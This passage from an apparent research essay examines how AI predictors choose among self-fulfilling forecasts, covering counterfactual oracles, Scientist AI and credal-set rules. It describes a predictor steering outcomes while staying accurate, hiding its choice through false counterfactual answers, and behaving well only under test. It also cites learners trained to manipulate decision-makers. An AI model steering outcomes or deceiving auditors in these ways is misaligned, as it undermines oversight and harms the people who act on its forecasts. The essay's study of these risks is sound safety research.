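One option is to ask a question whose answer can't affect the outcome. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, describe how to train a system to answer such a question. Their oracle is an AI system that can only answer questions, and they assume it would manipulate its readers if that earned a higher reward. On a small random share of occasions, which they call erasures, nobody sees the answer, and an automatic system later scores it against the outcome with a proper scoring rule. Otherwise, people read the answer, and the oracle's reward is zero regardless of the outcome.

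The reward is R = I × S(F, o), where F is the quantity in question, o is the oracle's answer, S is the score, and I is 1 if the answer is erased and 0 otherwise. Only erased answers can earn a reward, and an erased answer has no effect on F, so the best answer is the expected value of F given an erasure. This value is unique, however many fixed points the question has. For the founder, it is 0.4.

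The founder's case supports Heitzig's objection that such an answer describes the wrong world, since announcing 0.4 lowers her chance of success to 0.31. Armstrong and O'Rourke measured the same kind of gap when they trained a small neural network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If nobody saw the forecast, the companies made profits of 0, 1, 2, up to 25. If people saw it, a company made 70 per cent of that profit plus 60 per cent of the forecast. A company that would have made 6 therefore made 7.8 after a forecast of 6, and only a forecast of 10.5 would have come true.

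The network's error fell to zero on erased forecasts but could not on published ones, because even a perfectly trained network would forecast 30 per cent less profit for each company than the company would have earned if nobody had read the forecast. Under these rules, the mean squared error would be about 19.

The objection has less force when people ask for a warning. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that someone who asks an oracle to identify future risks wants its predictions to keep themselves from coming true. Suppose a hospital will run out of oxygen with probability 0.6 if nobody warns it, and that a forecast of p lowers this to 0.6(1 − p) because alarmed staff order more. The only consistent forecast is 0.375, which matches the risk that results from publishing it. Publishing the counterfactual answer, 0.6, lowers the risk to 0.24, so it makes the hospital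 safer. The staff also learn how likely they would be to run out if they did nothing.

For a founder who is deciding whether to give up her job, the counterfactual answer is wrong, and more training won't improve it. Armstrong and O'Rourke recognise this difficulty when they discuss a second kind of oracle, which must choose its answers from a short list and whose answers people always read. They recommend questions for which the best answer would stay the same if the oracle said nothing. The founder's question is close to the kind they consider worst, where the oracle can make an unlikely possibility likely by naming it, and so is "not so much describing the outcome, but determining it".

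Erasures also have practical limits. The automatic system must be able to find out the correct answer, so an oracle can learn to say whether a treatment works only if doctors sometimes test the treatment after an erasure. The questioners also must not ask a second oracle the same question after an erasure, because the first oracle would then predict a world in which people had read the second oracle's answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* avoids real erasures by having them happen only in the model that the oracle uses to choose its answer. But this gives up the evidence that real erasures supply about what happens when nobody reads an answer.

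### Why a predictor shouldn't treat its output as evidence

A different approach is to ask the predictor about the world in which people do read the forecast, but to separate that question from the choice of what to publish. The predictor then has to reason correctly about a forecast it might itself produce. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) shows how a model trained on other people's behaviour gets this wrong.

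In one example, one of two boxes contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box. A model learns from records of the expert's choices and what was in the boxes, but the records don't include what the expert knew. The model works perfectly as a predictor of the expert. Before the expert chooses, it gives each box a probability of 1/2, and once the expert opens box 1, it correctly predicts a prize.

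Now the model chooses a box itself by drawing from its own predictions. If it draws box 1 and conditions on this choice as it would on the expert's, it assigns probability 1 to the prize being in box 1. It would do the same for box 2 if it drew that instead. The true probability is 1/2, because the model chose without any information about the boxes.

Both calculations find the probability of a prize after opening box 1 by summing over the two possible locations, each weighted by its probability, and they differ only in the weights. Conditioning gives location 1 a weight of 1, since the expert would have opened box 1 only if the prize was there. Intervening, written do(open box 1), leaves both weights at 1/2. Ortega and colleagues conclude that a model can learn from the effects of its own actions but not from the actions themselves.

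Conditioning does no harm when the model's inputs include everything that guided the expert. If they include the prize's location, conditioning and intervening give the same answer. Intervening correctly also depends on having the right causal structure. If someone put the prize in whichever box the player opened, do(open box 1) would rightly make a prize in box 1 certain.

A forecaster that learned from analysts who had inspected banks' loan books can make the same mistake. If it draws a forecast of 0.9 for a bank whose books it has never seen and then conditions on that forecast, it will conclude that the loans are bad, although its only evidence is a number it drew itself.

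### Moving the choice outside the predictor

Bengio and colleagues build the distinction between evidence and intervention into Scientist AI, a proposed design from the research organisation LawZero. The design consists of a predictor, which estimates probabilities, and a "scaffold" of ordinary code, which selects which of them to release.

The predictor must be able to estimate how likely an event is if the system releases q as its forecast. Bengio and colleagues write this as Q(y | x, do(release = q)), where Q is the predictor, y is the event and x is the context. The intervention may change the probabilities the predictor assigns to future events, but not to past ones. For example, raising a founder's forecast may change her investors' later decisions, but not the quality of the product she has already built.

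For the founder, the answers to these questions make up the function g. The predictor should report g(0.4) = 0.31, g(0.8) = 0.8, and so on. Each number is a posterior probability determined by a fixed prior and fixed data, so each q has only one correct answer, even though three values of q are fixed points.

A question that doesn't specify the released forecast also has one correct answer, a posterior that averages over the forecasts the system might release. This average needn't be a consistent forecast. If all values from 0 to 1 were equally likely, the founder's average would be 0.46, but announcing 0.46 would lower her chance of success to 0.37. So a unique posterior gives the predictor a clear target but doesn't determine which forecast to publish.

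The second half of the requirement is that no learning signal may flow back to the predictor from the effects of a released forecast. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* illustrates why with a footballer who plays for Brazil in the World Cup and must predict the team's result. He can guarantee he is right by predicting defeat and throwing the game. Rewarding a predictor for the accuracy of its published forecasts would likewise encourage it to make them come true. *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes training only on hypothetical questions instead, which ask what would happen if the answer were q.

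The scaffold then looks for a forecast that satisfies

q = Q(y | x, do(release = q)),

which is the fixed-point condition with the predictor's estimates in place of the true reaction function. If no forecast satisfies it, the scaffold can choose one that comes as close as possible. For the modified program D, which returns 1 only when the forecast is below 1/2, the closest forecasts still miss by about 1/2. If several forecasts satisfy the condition, the scaffold must choose by explicit criteria that people can audit.

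The reason to take this choice away from the predictor is clearest when the choice recurs. Bengio and colleagues describe a marker that moves one step left or right at a time. If the predictor announces a probability between 1/4 and 3/4 that the marker will move right, the marker moves right with that probability, so every forecast in that range is correct. The predictor could announce 3/4 when the marker was left of position 10 and 1/4 when it was right of it. Starting from 0, the marker would reach 10 after about 20 steps on average and then stay nearby, and the predictor would have steered it there using only accurate forecasts.

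Bengio and colleagues try to prevent such steering with a symmetry condition, consequence-invariance. Roughly, a predictor must treat futures alike if its prior does not distinguish them. Left and right are interchangeable in this example, so the condition rules out steering towards 10 without steering equally hard towards −10. As they acknowledge, it doesn't rule out holding the marker at 0, because swapping left and right leaves 0 unchanged.

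### Is "lower predicted harm" a neutral criterion?

Bengio and colleagues allow the scaffold to judge forecasts by how well they satisfy the fixed-point condition and how well the predictor is calibrated on past data, among other criteria. Neither of these can separate 0.1 from 0.9 for the founder, because both forecasts satisfy the condition exactly and come from the same predictor. The scaffold may also prefer the forecast that gives a lower probability to a harmful event the designers specify beforehand. This criterion usually produces an answer. For the three-depositor bank, with failure as the harmful event, it selects 0, and the bank survives.

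That is a choice of outcome, because the designers have decided that the bank should survive and the scaffold publishes the forecast that makes it survive. Bengio and colleagues accept this when they say that any agency at deployment should be explicit and audited. They also call the definition of harm a normative decision that people have to make.

In the founder's case, that decision changes which forecast the scaffold should announce. Suppose investors put in 10 million dollars after a forecast of 0.9, but only 200,000 after a forecast of 0.1. If the harmful event is the failure of the start-up, the scaffold should announce 0.9, since failure then has a probability of only 0.1. If the harmful event is that investors lose more than a million dollars, the scaffold should announce 0.1, since they then have only 200,000 dollars to lose. Auditors could confirm that the scaffold had followed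 either definition, but they couldn't say which definition was neutral.

Fornasiere and colleagues suggest picking the least committal forecast of the future, a criterion that ignores consequences. If this means the forecast closest to 1/2, the founder hears 0.8. The bank's forecast is 1/2, so the bank fails half the time, although a forecast of 0 would have been just as accurate and would have saved it. Choosing the less harmful forecast seems better here, as long as nobody describes the result as a forecast without preferences.

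The design also includes a guardrail, which withholds a forecast if releasing it would raise the log-odds of harm by a set threshold or more, compared with releasing nothing. The log-odds is the logarithm of the probability of harm divided by the probability of no harm. Suppose the bank fails with probability 0.1 if the system releases nothing, which is a log-odds of −2.2. Releasing a forecast of 1/2 would raise the log-odds to 0, so a guardrail with a threshold of 1 would withhold it.

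But depositors might take a refusal to forecast as bad news. If the bank then failed with probability 0.9, releasing a forecast of 1/2 would lower the log-odds of failure from 2.2 to 0, and the guardrail would allow it. Bengio and colleagues note that their analysis assumes saying nothing is the cautious option, and that other settings need separate treatment.

A more basic difficulty is that the scaffold depends on the predictor's estimates of what would follow from forecasts it never releases. If the predictor tells the founder 0.9, nobody learns what would have happened after 0.1. A predictor that overestimated the harm from one candidate forecast could therefore determine the choice without the error ever being detected. Fornasiere and colleagues call accurate evaluation of such hypotheticals an open problem. Keeping consequences out of the training signal removes one incentive for biased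 estimates, but it does not correct the estimates.

### Reporting a set of probabilities

Heitzig would not let the scaffold choose either. His oracle reports a set of probabilities, called a credal set, instead of a single probability, and a fixed mathematical rule determines the set.

The rule needs a definition of consistency for sets. Let f(C) be the probability of the event after the oracle announces the set C. For a set with one member, f({p}) is g(p), and f(∅), the reaction to an empty answer, is the baseline of 0.4. Requiring only that f(C) belong to C would still leave the oracle to choose between {0.1} and {0.9}, because both satisfy this condition and no set that satisfies it is contained in both. The whole interval from 0 to 1 also satisfies it, whatever the question.

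Heitzig's stronger condition considers what readers may do with a set. A founder who hears that her chance is in C might narrow it down to some smaller set C′ and act as though the oracle had announced that. The report should still be correct if she does, and it should not include values that no such narrowing could produce. The condition is F(C) = C, where

F(C) = {f(C′) : C′ is a subset of C}.

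F(C) collects the reactions to every subset of C, including the empty set. Enlarging C can only add to this collection, because the larger set keeps all the old subsets and gains new ones. F therefore never decreases, even if g does. The Knaster–Tarski theorem applies to such operations on sets as well as to single-number reaction functions, so F has a least fixed point.

Call a set C self-contained if F(C) lies inside C. The interval from 0 to 1 is self-contained, so at least one such set exists. Let L be the set of numbers that belong to every self-contained set.

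1. If C is self-contained, L lies inside C, so F(L) lies inside F(C), which lies inside C. This is true of every self-contained C, so F(L) lies inside L.
2. Applying F to both sides shows that F(F(L)) lies inside F(L). So F(L) is self-contained, and L lies inside F(L).
3. L and F(L) therefore lie inside each other, which makes them equal.

Every fixed point is self-contained, so L lies inside all of them. The empty set is a subset of every set, so L always contains the baseline and is never empty. If the forecast has no effect on the event, L contains only the event's probability, and the oracle gives an ordinary forecast.

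One can also build L from below, starting with the empty set and applying F again and again. For the founder, this requires a formula for her reaction to sets. Heitzig assumes that she and her investors respond to the midpoint m of the announced range, but that ambiguity unsettles them and pulls the outcome back towards 0.4. If the range has width w, then

f(C) = (1 − 0.6w)g(m) + 0.6w × 0.4.

The first application of F gives {0.40}. The second adds g(0.40) = 0.31. The third adds 0.23 as the reaction to 0.31 alone and 0.27 as the reaction to 0.31 and 0.40 together. Later steps fill in more of the range below.

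### Why the founder never hears 0.8 or 0.9

Heitzig's computation ends with a set containing every value from 0.10 to about 0.26, plus some isolated points such as 0.27, 0.31 and 0.40. Of the three fixed points, the set contains only the one at 0.1.

The interval from 0.1 to 0.4 shows why. Any part of it has a midpoint m between 0.1 and 0.4, so g(m) is between 0.10 and 0.31. The ambiguity term then moves the result towards 0.4 without passing it, so no reading of the interval can lead outside it. The interval is therefore self-contained, and L must lie inside it. The iteration begins at 0.4, below the unstable fixed point at 0.8, and never crosses that point.

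Heitzig also offers an "even-handed" version whose report includes every consistent forecast. It starts with the set containing the baseline and all the fixed points, here 0.1, 0.4, 0.8 and 0.9, and enlarges this set until F leaves it unchanged. The result is the whole interval from 0.1 to 0.9.

Both versions follow a rule fixed in advance, but the choice between them affects the founder. Under Heitzig's formula, her start-up has a 22 per cent chance of success if the oracle announces the least set and a 41 per cent chance if it announces the even-handed set. If the oracle had announced 0.9, the chance would have been 90 per cent and the forecast would have been correct. Heitzig says he wants to remove the oracle's choice, not its influence, but in this case declining to choose leaves the founder worse off than choosing 0.9 would have.

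### From the baseline to an equilibrium

A set with gaps is awkward to report, so Heitzig also considers an oracle that may announce only intervals. He proves that the least consistent interval has a simple form under three conditions:

- g is continuous.
- g never decreases.
- The reaction to a set always lies within the range of the reactions to its individual members.

If we start from the baseline a and keep replacing the forecast with the probability it would produce, as in repeated retraining, the forecasts move in one direction because g never decreases, and they converge to a fixed point p* because g is continuous. The least interval runs from a to p*. For the founder, the sequence is 0.40, 0.31, 0.23, 0.17, 0.14 and so on down to 0.1, so the theorem would give the interval from 0.1 to 0.4. Armstrong and O'Rourke's oracle would answer 0.4, while 0.1 is the consistent forecast that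 she would reach if she kept asking and correcting.

Heitzig notes that the founder's example breaks the third condition, and he blames this for the gaps in her least set. The formula does break the condition near 1, where announcing the range from 0.98 to 1 produces 0.941, although announcing any single number in that range would produce at least 0.945. But the condition holds for every set inside the interval from 0.1 to 0.4, where the whole construction takes place, so restricting her oracle to intervals does give 0.1 to 0.4.

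The gaps arise more simply, because without the restriction to intervals the set includes only values that some reading produces or that such readings approach. The highest reaction to any nonempty part of the interval is g(0.40) = 0.31, so the set contains nothing between 0.31 and the baseline. Heitzig's own appendix also gives an example that meets all three conditions and still yields a string of isolated points.

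The designer also chooses which family of sets to permit, and each family gives its own least set. If all sets are permitted, the least set can omit the equilibrium that the readings approach, so Heitzig also requires a set to include its limits. Intervals suit a single probability, and convex sets suit questions with more than two outcomes. Rounding the endpoints to a fixed number of decimals ensures that the computation finishes.

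### How much the baseline decides

The theorem shows that the baseline, which is what would happen if the oracle said nothing, selects among the equilibria. If the founder's g stays the same and her investors' reactions meet all three conditions, a baseline of 0.79 gives the interval from 0.1 to 0.79, and a baseline of 0.81 gives the interval from 0.81 to 0.9. This two-point difference changes the report from mostly pessimistic to firmly optimistic.

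Heitzig defends leaving out the other equilibria by arguing that someone who honestly starts from the baseline won't reach them. This is true of a founder who keeps asking and revising, but one who asks only once makes no series of revisions, and a forecast of 0.9 would have been as accurate for her as 0.1. The starting point excludes 0.9, much as the first published forecast determines where retraining ends up.

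The baseline is a fact about the world, unlike the order in which a program lists its queries. Erasures could test it, since they show what happens when people ask and get no answer. But how people interpret a refusal depends on when the oracle usually refuses. If it refuses only when the news is bad, investors will learn to treat silence as a warning, and the baseline will fall.

The oracle also has to estimate reactions to answers that nobody has received. With endpoints in whole percentages, there are 5,151 possible intervals, and each question reveals the outcome for only one. The third condition makes this much easier, because the oracle then needs only g. Heitzig lists estimating unobserved reactions among his open questions.

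The construction can also report a wide set when only one single forecast is consistent. On the road that drivers avoid when they expect a jam, f({p}) = 1 − p. If drivers respond to the midpoint of a set, and the baseline probability of a jam without a forecast is 0.2, the construction produces 0.2, then 0.8, then 0.5, then 0.35 and 0.65, and eventually fills the interval from 0.2 to 0.8. Yet 1/2 is the only consistent single forecast, so the designer could have published it without having to choose among several. Because the baseline always belongs to the set, the oracle can report a single number only if that number is the baseline.

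Heitzig proposes his rule as a criterion for the scaffold in the Scientist AI design, where it would replace human judgement in choosing among fixed points. He says the fit is imperfect, because that scaffold releases one forecast and his oracle reports a set. A reader who has to act on the set may still need to choose a single number.

### Letting the players' preferences decide

Cooperative oracles, by contrast, use the outcomes explicitly. They are reflective oracles that meet an extra condition based on the utilities of the players in a game. Each player consists of two programs, one that makes the player's move and one that computes the player's utility.

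Under some reflective oracles, the two lost friends go to the museum, and under others they go to the station, which both friends prefer. Switching from the museum to the station is a Pareto improvement, meaning it makes someone better off and nobody worse off, so under a cooperative oracle they go to the station.

A simple Pareto test over all possible players would fail. Suppose a rival gets a utility of 1 whenever the friends miss each other. Moving the friends from the mixed equilibrium to the station then makes the rival worse off, so the mixed equilibrium would pass the test even though it is the worst equilibrium for the friends. Every utility program has an opposite that some other program computes, so every improvement would make some possible player worse off.

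The definition of a cooperative oracle therefore takes account of who depends on whom. A player depends on another if either of its programs asks the oracle about the other, directly or through further players. A change of oracle counts as an improvement for a player if three things are true:

- That player gains.
- Nobody on whom the player depends loses.
- Everybody who does not depend on the player gets the same utility as before.

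The rival's utility depends on the friends, but theirs doesn't depend on him, so his loss no longer blocks the improvement. The last condition rules out improving the result in one game by worsening the result in an unrelated one. In an infinite chain of players, a series of improvements may continue forever without reaching a best oracle, so the definition also allows limits of such series.

This rule can select only among forecasts that the players' programs make consistent. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players who always choose their best response have one equilibrium, in which both defect, and a cooperative oracle can't change that. Suppose instead that each player samples from the other's completed distribution and copies the result, so both cooperate with the same probability x. Every value of x is then consistent. With the same payoffs as in the game between copies, each player's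 expected payoff is 1 + x, so a cooperative oracle selects x = 1.

The result is fragile. If one player tries to gain a small advantage by cooperating with a probability 0.01 lower than the other's, the only consistent value is x = 0, and both defect. A player that matches the other is too generous, because it cooperates with an opponent that would have cooperated regardless. Nobody has found a decision rule that makes good use of a cooperative oracle in every game.

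The main objection to using this rule for forecasts is that somebody has to supply the preferences. If all three depositors want their bank to survive, moving from a forecast of 1 to a forecast of 0 is an improvement, so the oracle selects 0. But if one depositor has bet heavily on the bank's failure, neither forecast is an improvement on the other, because the other two depend on her decision to withdraw and her loss therefore counts. The same is true for the lost friends if one prefers the station and the other the museum.

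Players who have written their own utility programs and chosen to share an oracle can easily state their preferences, and doing so spares them some bad equilibria that reflectivity allows. A public forecaster's readers, however, want different things and never agreed on whose wishes should count. The lower-harm rule can still choose a forecast, because its designers have picked one event to avoid. A cooperative oracle takes every player's preferences into account, so it often leaves the choice open when the readers disagree.

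## Would consistency checks reveal why a predictor gave one self-fulfilling answer and not another?

A rule for choosing among consistent forecasts is useful only if someone can check that the predictor follows it. Otherwise, a system that only answers questions might still determine what happens. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) raise this concern in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, writing that if several predictions would each come true, even a purely predictive system is "effectively getting to freely choose which of these self-fulfilling prophecies to provide".

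Their remedy is to make sure that every question has a single correct probability. They want to rule out questions with contradictory premises, because a conditional probability is undefined when its condition has probability zero, and any answer would then satisfy the training objective. But the question of whether the three-depositor bank will fail has no contradictory premise, and 0, 1/2 and 1 are still all correct answers to it.

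### Two perfect records

Suppose one forecaster always reports a failure probability of 0 for such banks and another always reports 1. An auditor first checks whether each forecaster's answers to related questions are consistent. The first forecaster also gives probability 1 to nobody withdrawing, and the second gives probability 1 to all three depositors withdrawing. In both cases, the probabilities of zero, one, two and three withdrawals add up to 1, and the probability of failure equals the probability of two or more withdrawals. No further question about the bank will produce a contradiction, because each set of answers describes a possible course of events.

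The auditor then compares forecasts with outcomes. After 100 banks, one forecaster has reported 0 every time and seen no failures, while the other has reported 1 every time and seen 100 failures, so both are perfectly calibrated. Someone who saw only these records would conclude that one forecaster had assessed 100 sound banks and the other 100 weak ones.

Perdomo considers more demanding tests, which use the details of a case, the forecast and the outcome to try to distinguish real outcomes from ones drawn at random with the forecast probability. For these two forecasters, the random draws have exactly the same distribution as the real outcomes, so both pass every such test. Perdomo notes that data like these can make it seem as if the predictor has no influence and is simply very good. He also proves that a predictor that passes a suitable set of these tests is performatively stable. Passing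 them therefore shows that the forecaster is at a fixed point, but not how it reached that point.

Checking accuracy separately within groups of cases doesn't reveal why a predictor chose one answer over another. A predictor could give one owner's banks a failure probability of 0 and competitors' identical banks a probability of 1. Its forecasts would be accurate within every group, including each owner's banks, even though they ruined the competitors.

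This limits the safety argument that Bengio and colleagues later made for their own design. They argue that a dangerous predictor would have to make many coordinated errors, which rarely occur by chance and which their training does not reward, but a predictor can choose among fixed points without making any errors. Their design avoids this problem by taking the choice away from the predictor. The argument would not cover a language model that publishes its own forecasts.

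### Asking the predictor to explain itself

The auditor could ask the predictor why it reported 1, but *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) gives a reason to distrust the reply. It compared ways of predicting how language models behave on nine measures, including sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task is scored). The models' direct reports about themselves correlated with their behaviour at only 0.04 on average, while the average behaviour of other models gave a correlation of 0.53. Models that saw their own past record reached 0.19, but an analyst with the same record reached 0.28. These measures concern general behaviour, and a model might know more about its reasons for a particular forecast, but these results don't suggest that it would.

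### Mapping the reaction function

Three other proposed tests would examine the predictor's answers instead of its explanations. No published study appears to have run any of them on a trained predictor.

One is to ask for the probability of failure under do(forecast = p) for many values of p. For the bank, a predictor with an accurate model would answer 0, 0.16, 0.5, 0.84 and 1 for forecasts of 0, 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 and 1. The auditor would learn that a forecaster that reported 1 could have reported 0 just as accurately, but not why it reported 1.

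The question has to specify an intervention, because the condition "given that you report 0" has probability zero for a predictor that never reports 0.

The auditor can also miss fixed points. If she asks about the founder's start-up at the same five values, she finds only the fixed point near 0.1, because the resulting probability is below the announced one at 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 and 1. A finer grid helps only if the answers are accurate. Between 0.8 and 0.9, the resulting probability exceeds the announced one by less than half a percentage point, so a slight underestimate would hide the other two fixed points.

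A dishonest predictor could also hide its choice by giving false answers about what would happen if it published other forecasts. The laws of probability don't connect these answers to its answer about the published forecast, because they describe different situations. Only publishing other forecasts for some similar banks would expose the false answers.

Isolating a prediction's effect on its audience is easy with simulated depositors but hard with real people. *Price as Focal Point* (2026), which examines how prediction markets affect politics, points out that donors, journalists and campaigners react to polls, debates and market prices all at once. Separating the effect of the prices would require natural experiments, in which something shifts the prices without changing anything else, or statistical methods that the literature does not yet have.

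Asking for conditional forecasts avoids some of this difficulty. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* calls a target forecast-invariant if its probability, given how the audience reacts, does not depend on the forecast. The bank's failure has probability 0 given zero or one withdrawals and probability 1 given two or three, whatever forecast is published. Each of these conditional questions has one correct answer, so outcomes can expose a wrong one. But the answers can't be used to predict how many depositors will withdraw, because that depends on which forecast the predictor chooses.

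Conditional forecasts can also steer a reader who acts on them. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) repeats an example by Othman and Sandholm in which a reader picks whichever of two actions has the higher reported chance of success. The true chances are 0.5 and 0.25, and the forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. If the forecaster reports honestly, the reader takes the better action and the expected score is −0.69. If it reports 0.2 for the better action, the reader takes the other one, whose outcome is easier to predict, and the expected score rises to −0.56. Because the reader never takes the better action, no outcome can show that the forecast for it was false.

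### Checking answers against a declared rule

The auditor could instead ask the designers to declare their selection rule and then check it against the predictor's answers to many questions, using simulated audiences whose reaction functions she knows. She would need questions to which the candidate rules give different answers. For the bank, a rule that minimises the probability of failure gives 0, but so does repeated correction from any low starting forecast. The founder's question is more informative because minimising the probability of failure gives 0.9, choosing the forecast closest to 1/2 gives 0.8, and repeated correction from the baseline gives 0.1.

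This test usually catches frequent departures from the rule but often misses rare ones. If the predictor departs from the rule on 5 per cent of questions, a test of 100 questions has a 99.4 per cent chance of including at least one departure. If it departs on one question in a thousand, the chance is only 9.5 per cent. Those rare cases may be the ones that matter. A predictor might also follow the rule only during tests. Bengio and colleagues cite evidence that AI systems can detect when someone is evaluating them and adjust their behaviour.

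They also suggest a statistical sign of intention, which is that the predictor reliably produces an outcome that unaimed behaviour would almost never reach. Suppose an auditor asks about 20 identical banks, ten of which share an owner, and the predictor saves exactly those ten. A predictor that tossed a coin to choose between 0 and 1 for each bank would do this about once in a million times. But the auditor has to think of checking who owns the banks. A long run of identical answers is not a sign of intention, because a search that always tries low numbers first would save all 20 banks.

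### Swapping the outcomes

A third proposal is to test for a symmetry that Heitzig requires of his own rule, which gives equivalent answers whether the question is about an event or its opposite. The auditor could ask for one bank's probability of failure and an identical bank's probability of survival. A predictor that favours low numbers would report 0 both times, so the first bank would survive and the second would fail. The exponential scoring rule that rewards the highest fixed point would produce the opposite pattern. In either case, both forecasts would come true, because each bank has its own depositors. The forecasts would therefore pass a calibration check, but comparing them would show that the wording of the question decided which bank failed.

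A predictor that favours failure itself would pass this test, because it would report 1 for failure and 0 for survival, which are consistent.

To detect a preference for an outcome, the auditor has to change what the outcomes mean while keeping the reaction function the same. She can do this with the bank's function because f(1 − p) = 1 − f(p), which makes the two outcomes mathematically interchangeable. She could describe three people who each press a button with the announced probability, and say in one version that two or more presses close the bank and in the other that they save it. If the predictor announces 1 in the first version and 0 in the second, the bank closes both times, so the predictor's choice depends on the harm rather than the number. This test would still miss a preference that appears only in particular cases, such as when a certain person owns the bank.

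### Learners that change their own data

Experiments so far have tested the related question of whether training leads a learner to influence the data its performance depends on. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) built two small problems in which a learner could improve its results this way, although its designers didn't intend it to.

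In one problem, the learner predicts two random numbers in every round. Both average zero, so the best prediction for each is 0. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number stops varying in the next round. This adds at least 0.25 to the expected squared error now and reduces the error later. Learners trained by ordinary gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a model's parameters to reduce its current error, almost never predicted more than 0.5 for the second number.

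Population-based training, which trains many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, gave a different result. It often produced learners that made the manipulative prediction, especially with large populations and frequent replacement. Performance was measured the same way, so the difference came from the training method. A calibration test would detect these learners, because they predict more than 0.5 for a number that averages zero, but it would miss a forecaster that steers the bank, because that forecaster's predictions are accurate.

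The other problem is a prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move. Defecting always earns 1/2 more in the current round, but cooperating earns 1 more in the next. Krueger and colleagues set the agent to count only the current reward, so it should have defected. But with Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of each action's reward, the agent kept cooperating about 80 to 90 per cent of the time in three of five runs. It mostly repeated its moves, so it usually saw cooperation follow cooperation, for a reward of 0, and defection follow defection, for a reward of −1/2. It had in effect learned to treat its action as evidence about its previous move, although nobody gave it a decision rule that conditions on actions. Five runs are too few to show how often this happens.

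Krueger and colleagues also tried moving learners between copies of the environment, so that each learner's influence benefited whichever learner came next. This largely removed the behaviour in both small problems, but it didn't work well in a simulated news recommender. There, population-based training raised accuracy faster than ordinary training and changed users' interests faster and further. The simulation assumed that recommendations change people's interests, so it doesn't measure the size of the effect on real readers.

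Hudson trained networks to forecast the results of eight actions, each with eight possible outcomes. A simulated decision-maker read the forecasts and then chose an action. Networks rewarded for accuracy on the chosen action learned to steer the decision-maker towards predictable actions. They became the most accurate of all the networks on the actions taken, but their accuracy across all eight actions fell sharply after an initial rise, and the decision-maker stopped getting better results. An auditor who checked only forecasts with known outcomes would have ranked these networks first.

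Hudson avoided this by scoring each forecast relative to a competing forecast for the same action, so steering towards an easier action raises both scores and gives no advantage. But in the manipulative case, the training deliberately adjusted the networks for their effect on the decision, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary training would produce manipulative behaviour. Hudson suggests that such behaviour could arise if a model learned to search for high-scoring predictions, or if a model trained only on historical data detected after deployment that it could influence outcomes.

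In an experiment reported in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026), 201 people repeated a choice task for five rounds and found out after each round what an AI system had predicted they would do. The system followed a fixed policy, so it could not learn from their choices, yet its accuracy rose from 50.7 to 59.2 per cent as people's choices came to match its predictions. Rising accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a predictor has learned anything about its audience.

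No preprint from 2025 or 2026 appears to report an experiment in which a language model's forecasts affect the outcomes it forecasts. The three-depositor bank would be enough for such an experiment, with simulated depositors who read the probability the model gives and withdraw with that probability.

### From ideal predictors to trained networks

Trained networks can also face several self-fulfilling answers, because the reaction function determines which answers are self-fulfilling. A single accurate forecast for the bank must be 0, 1/2 or 1, whether a reflective oracle, a neural network or a person makes it, and something must determine which of the three the predictor gives.

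A network trained by gradient descent is not guaranteed to find a fixed point. Reflective oracles provide one by definition but are uncomputable, and a logical inductor's guarantees hold only in the limit. Neither construction describes gradient descent, which reduces average error on training examples without checking whether a forecast would still be correct after publication. A network trained on start-ups that had received no forecasts might learn to give the founder her baseline of 0.4, which would stop being correct once published. Retraining on the results of published forecasts can correct such an error, but it doesn't always converge.

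Agreement between predictors doesn't carry over either, because two networks with different training histories don't share an oracle. One may expect the bank to survive while the other expects it to fail.

Perdomo's efficient algorithm gives a weaker guarantee. It makes forecasts for n rounds, observes the outcomes and then forecasts by picking one of its n past prediction rules at random. For 100 tests that vary continuously with the forecast, the average error in every test is, with 99 per cent confidence, at most about 0.22 after 10,000 rounds and 0.022 after a million. This guarantee requires the audience to keep reacting in the same way, and it applies to this procedure, not to language models in general. It also does not determine which fixed point the forecasts approach.
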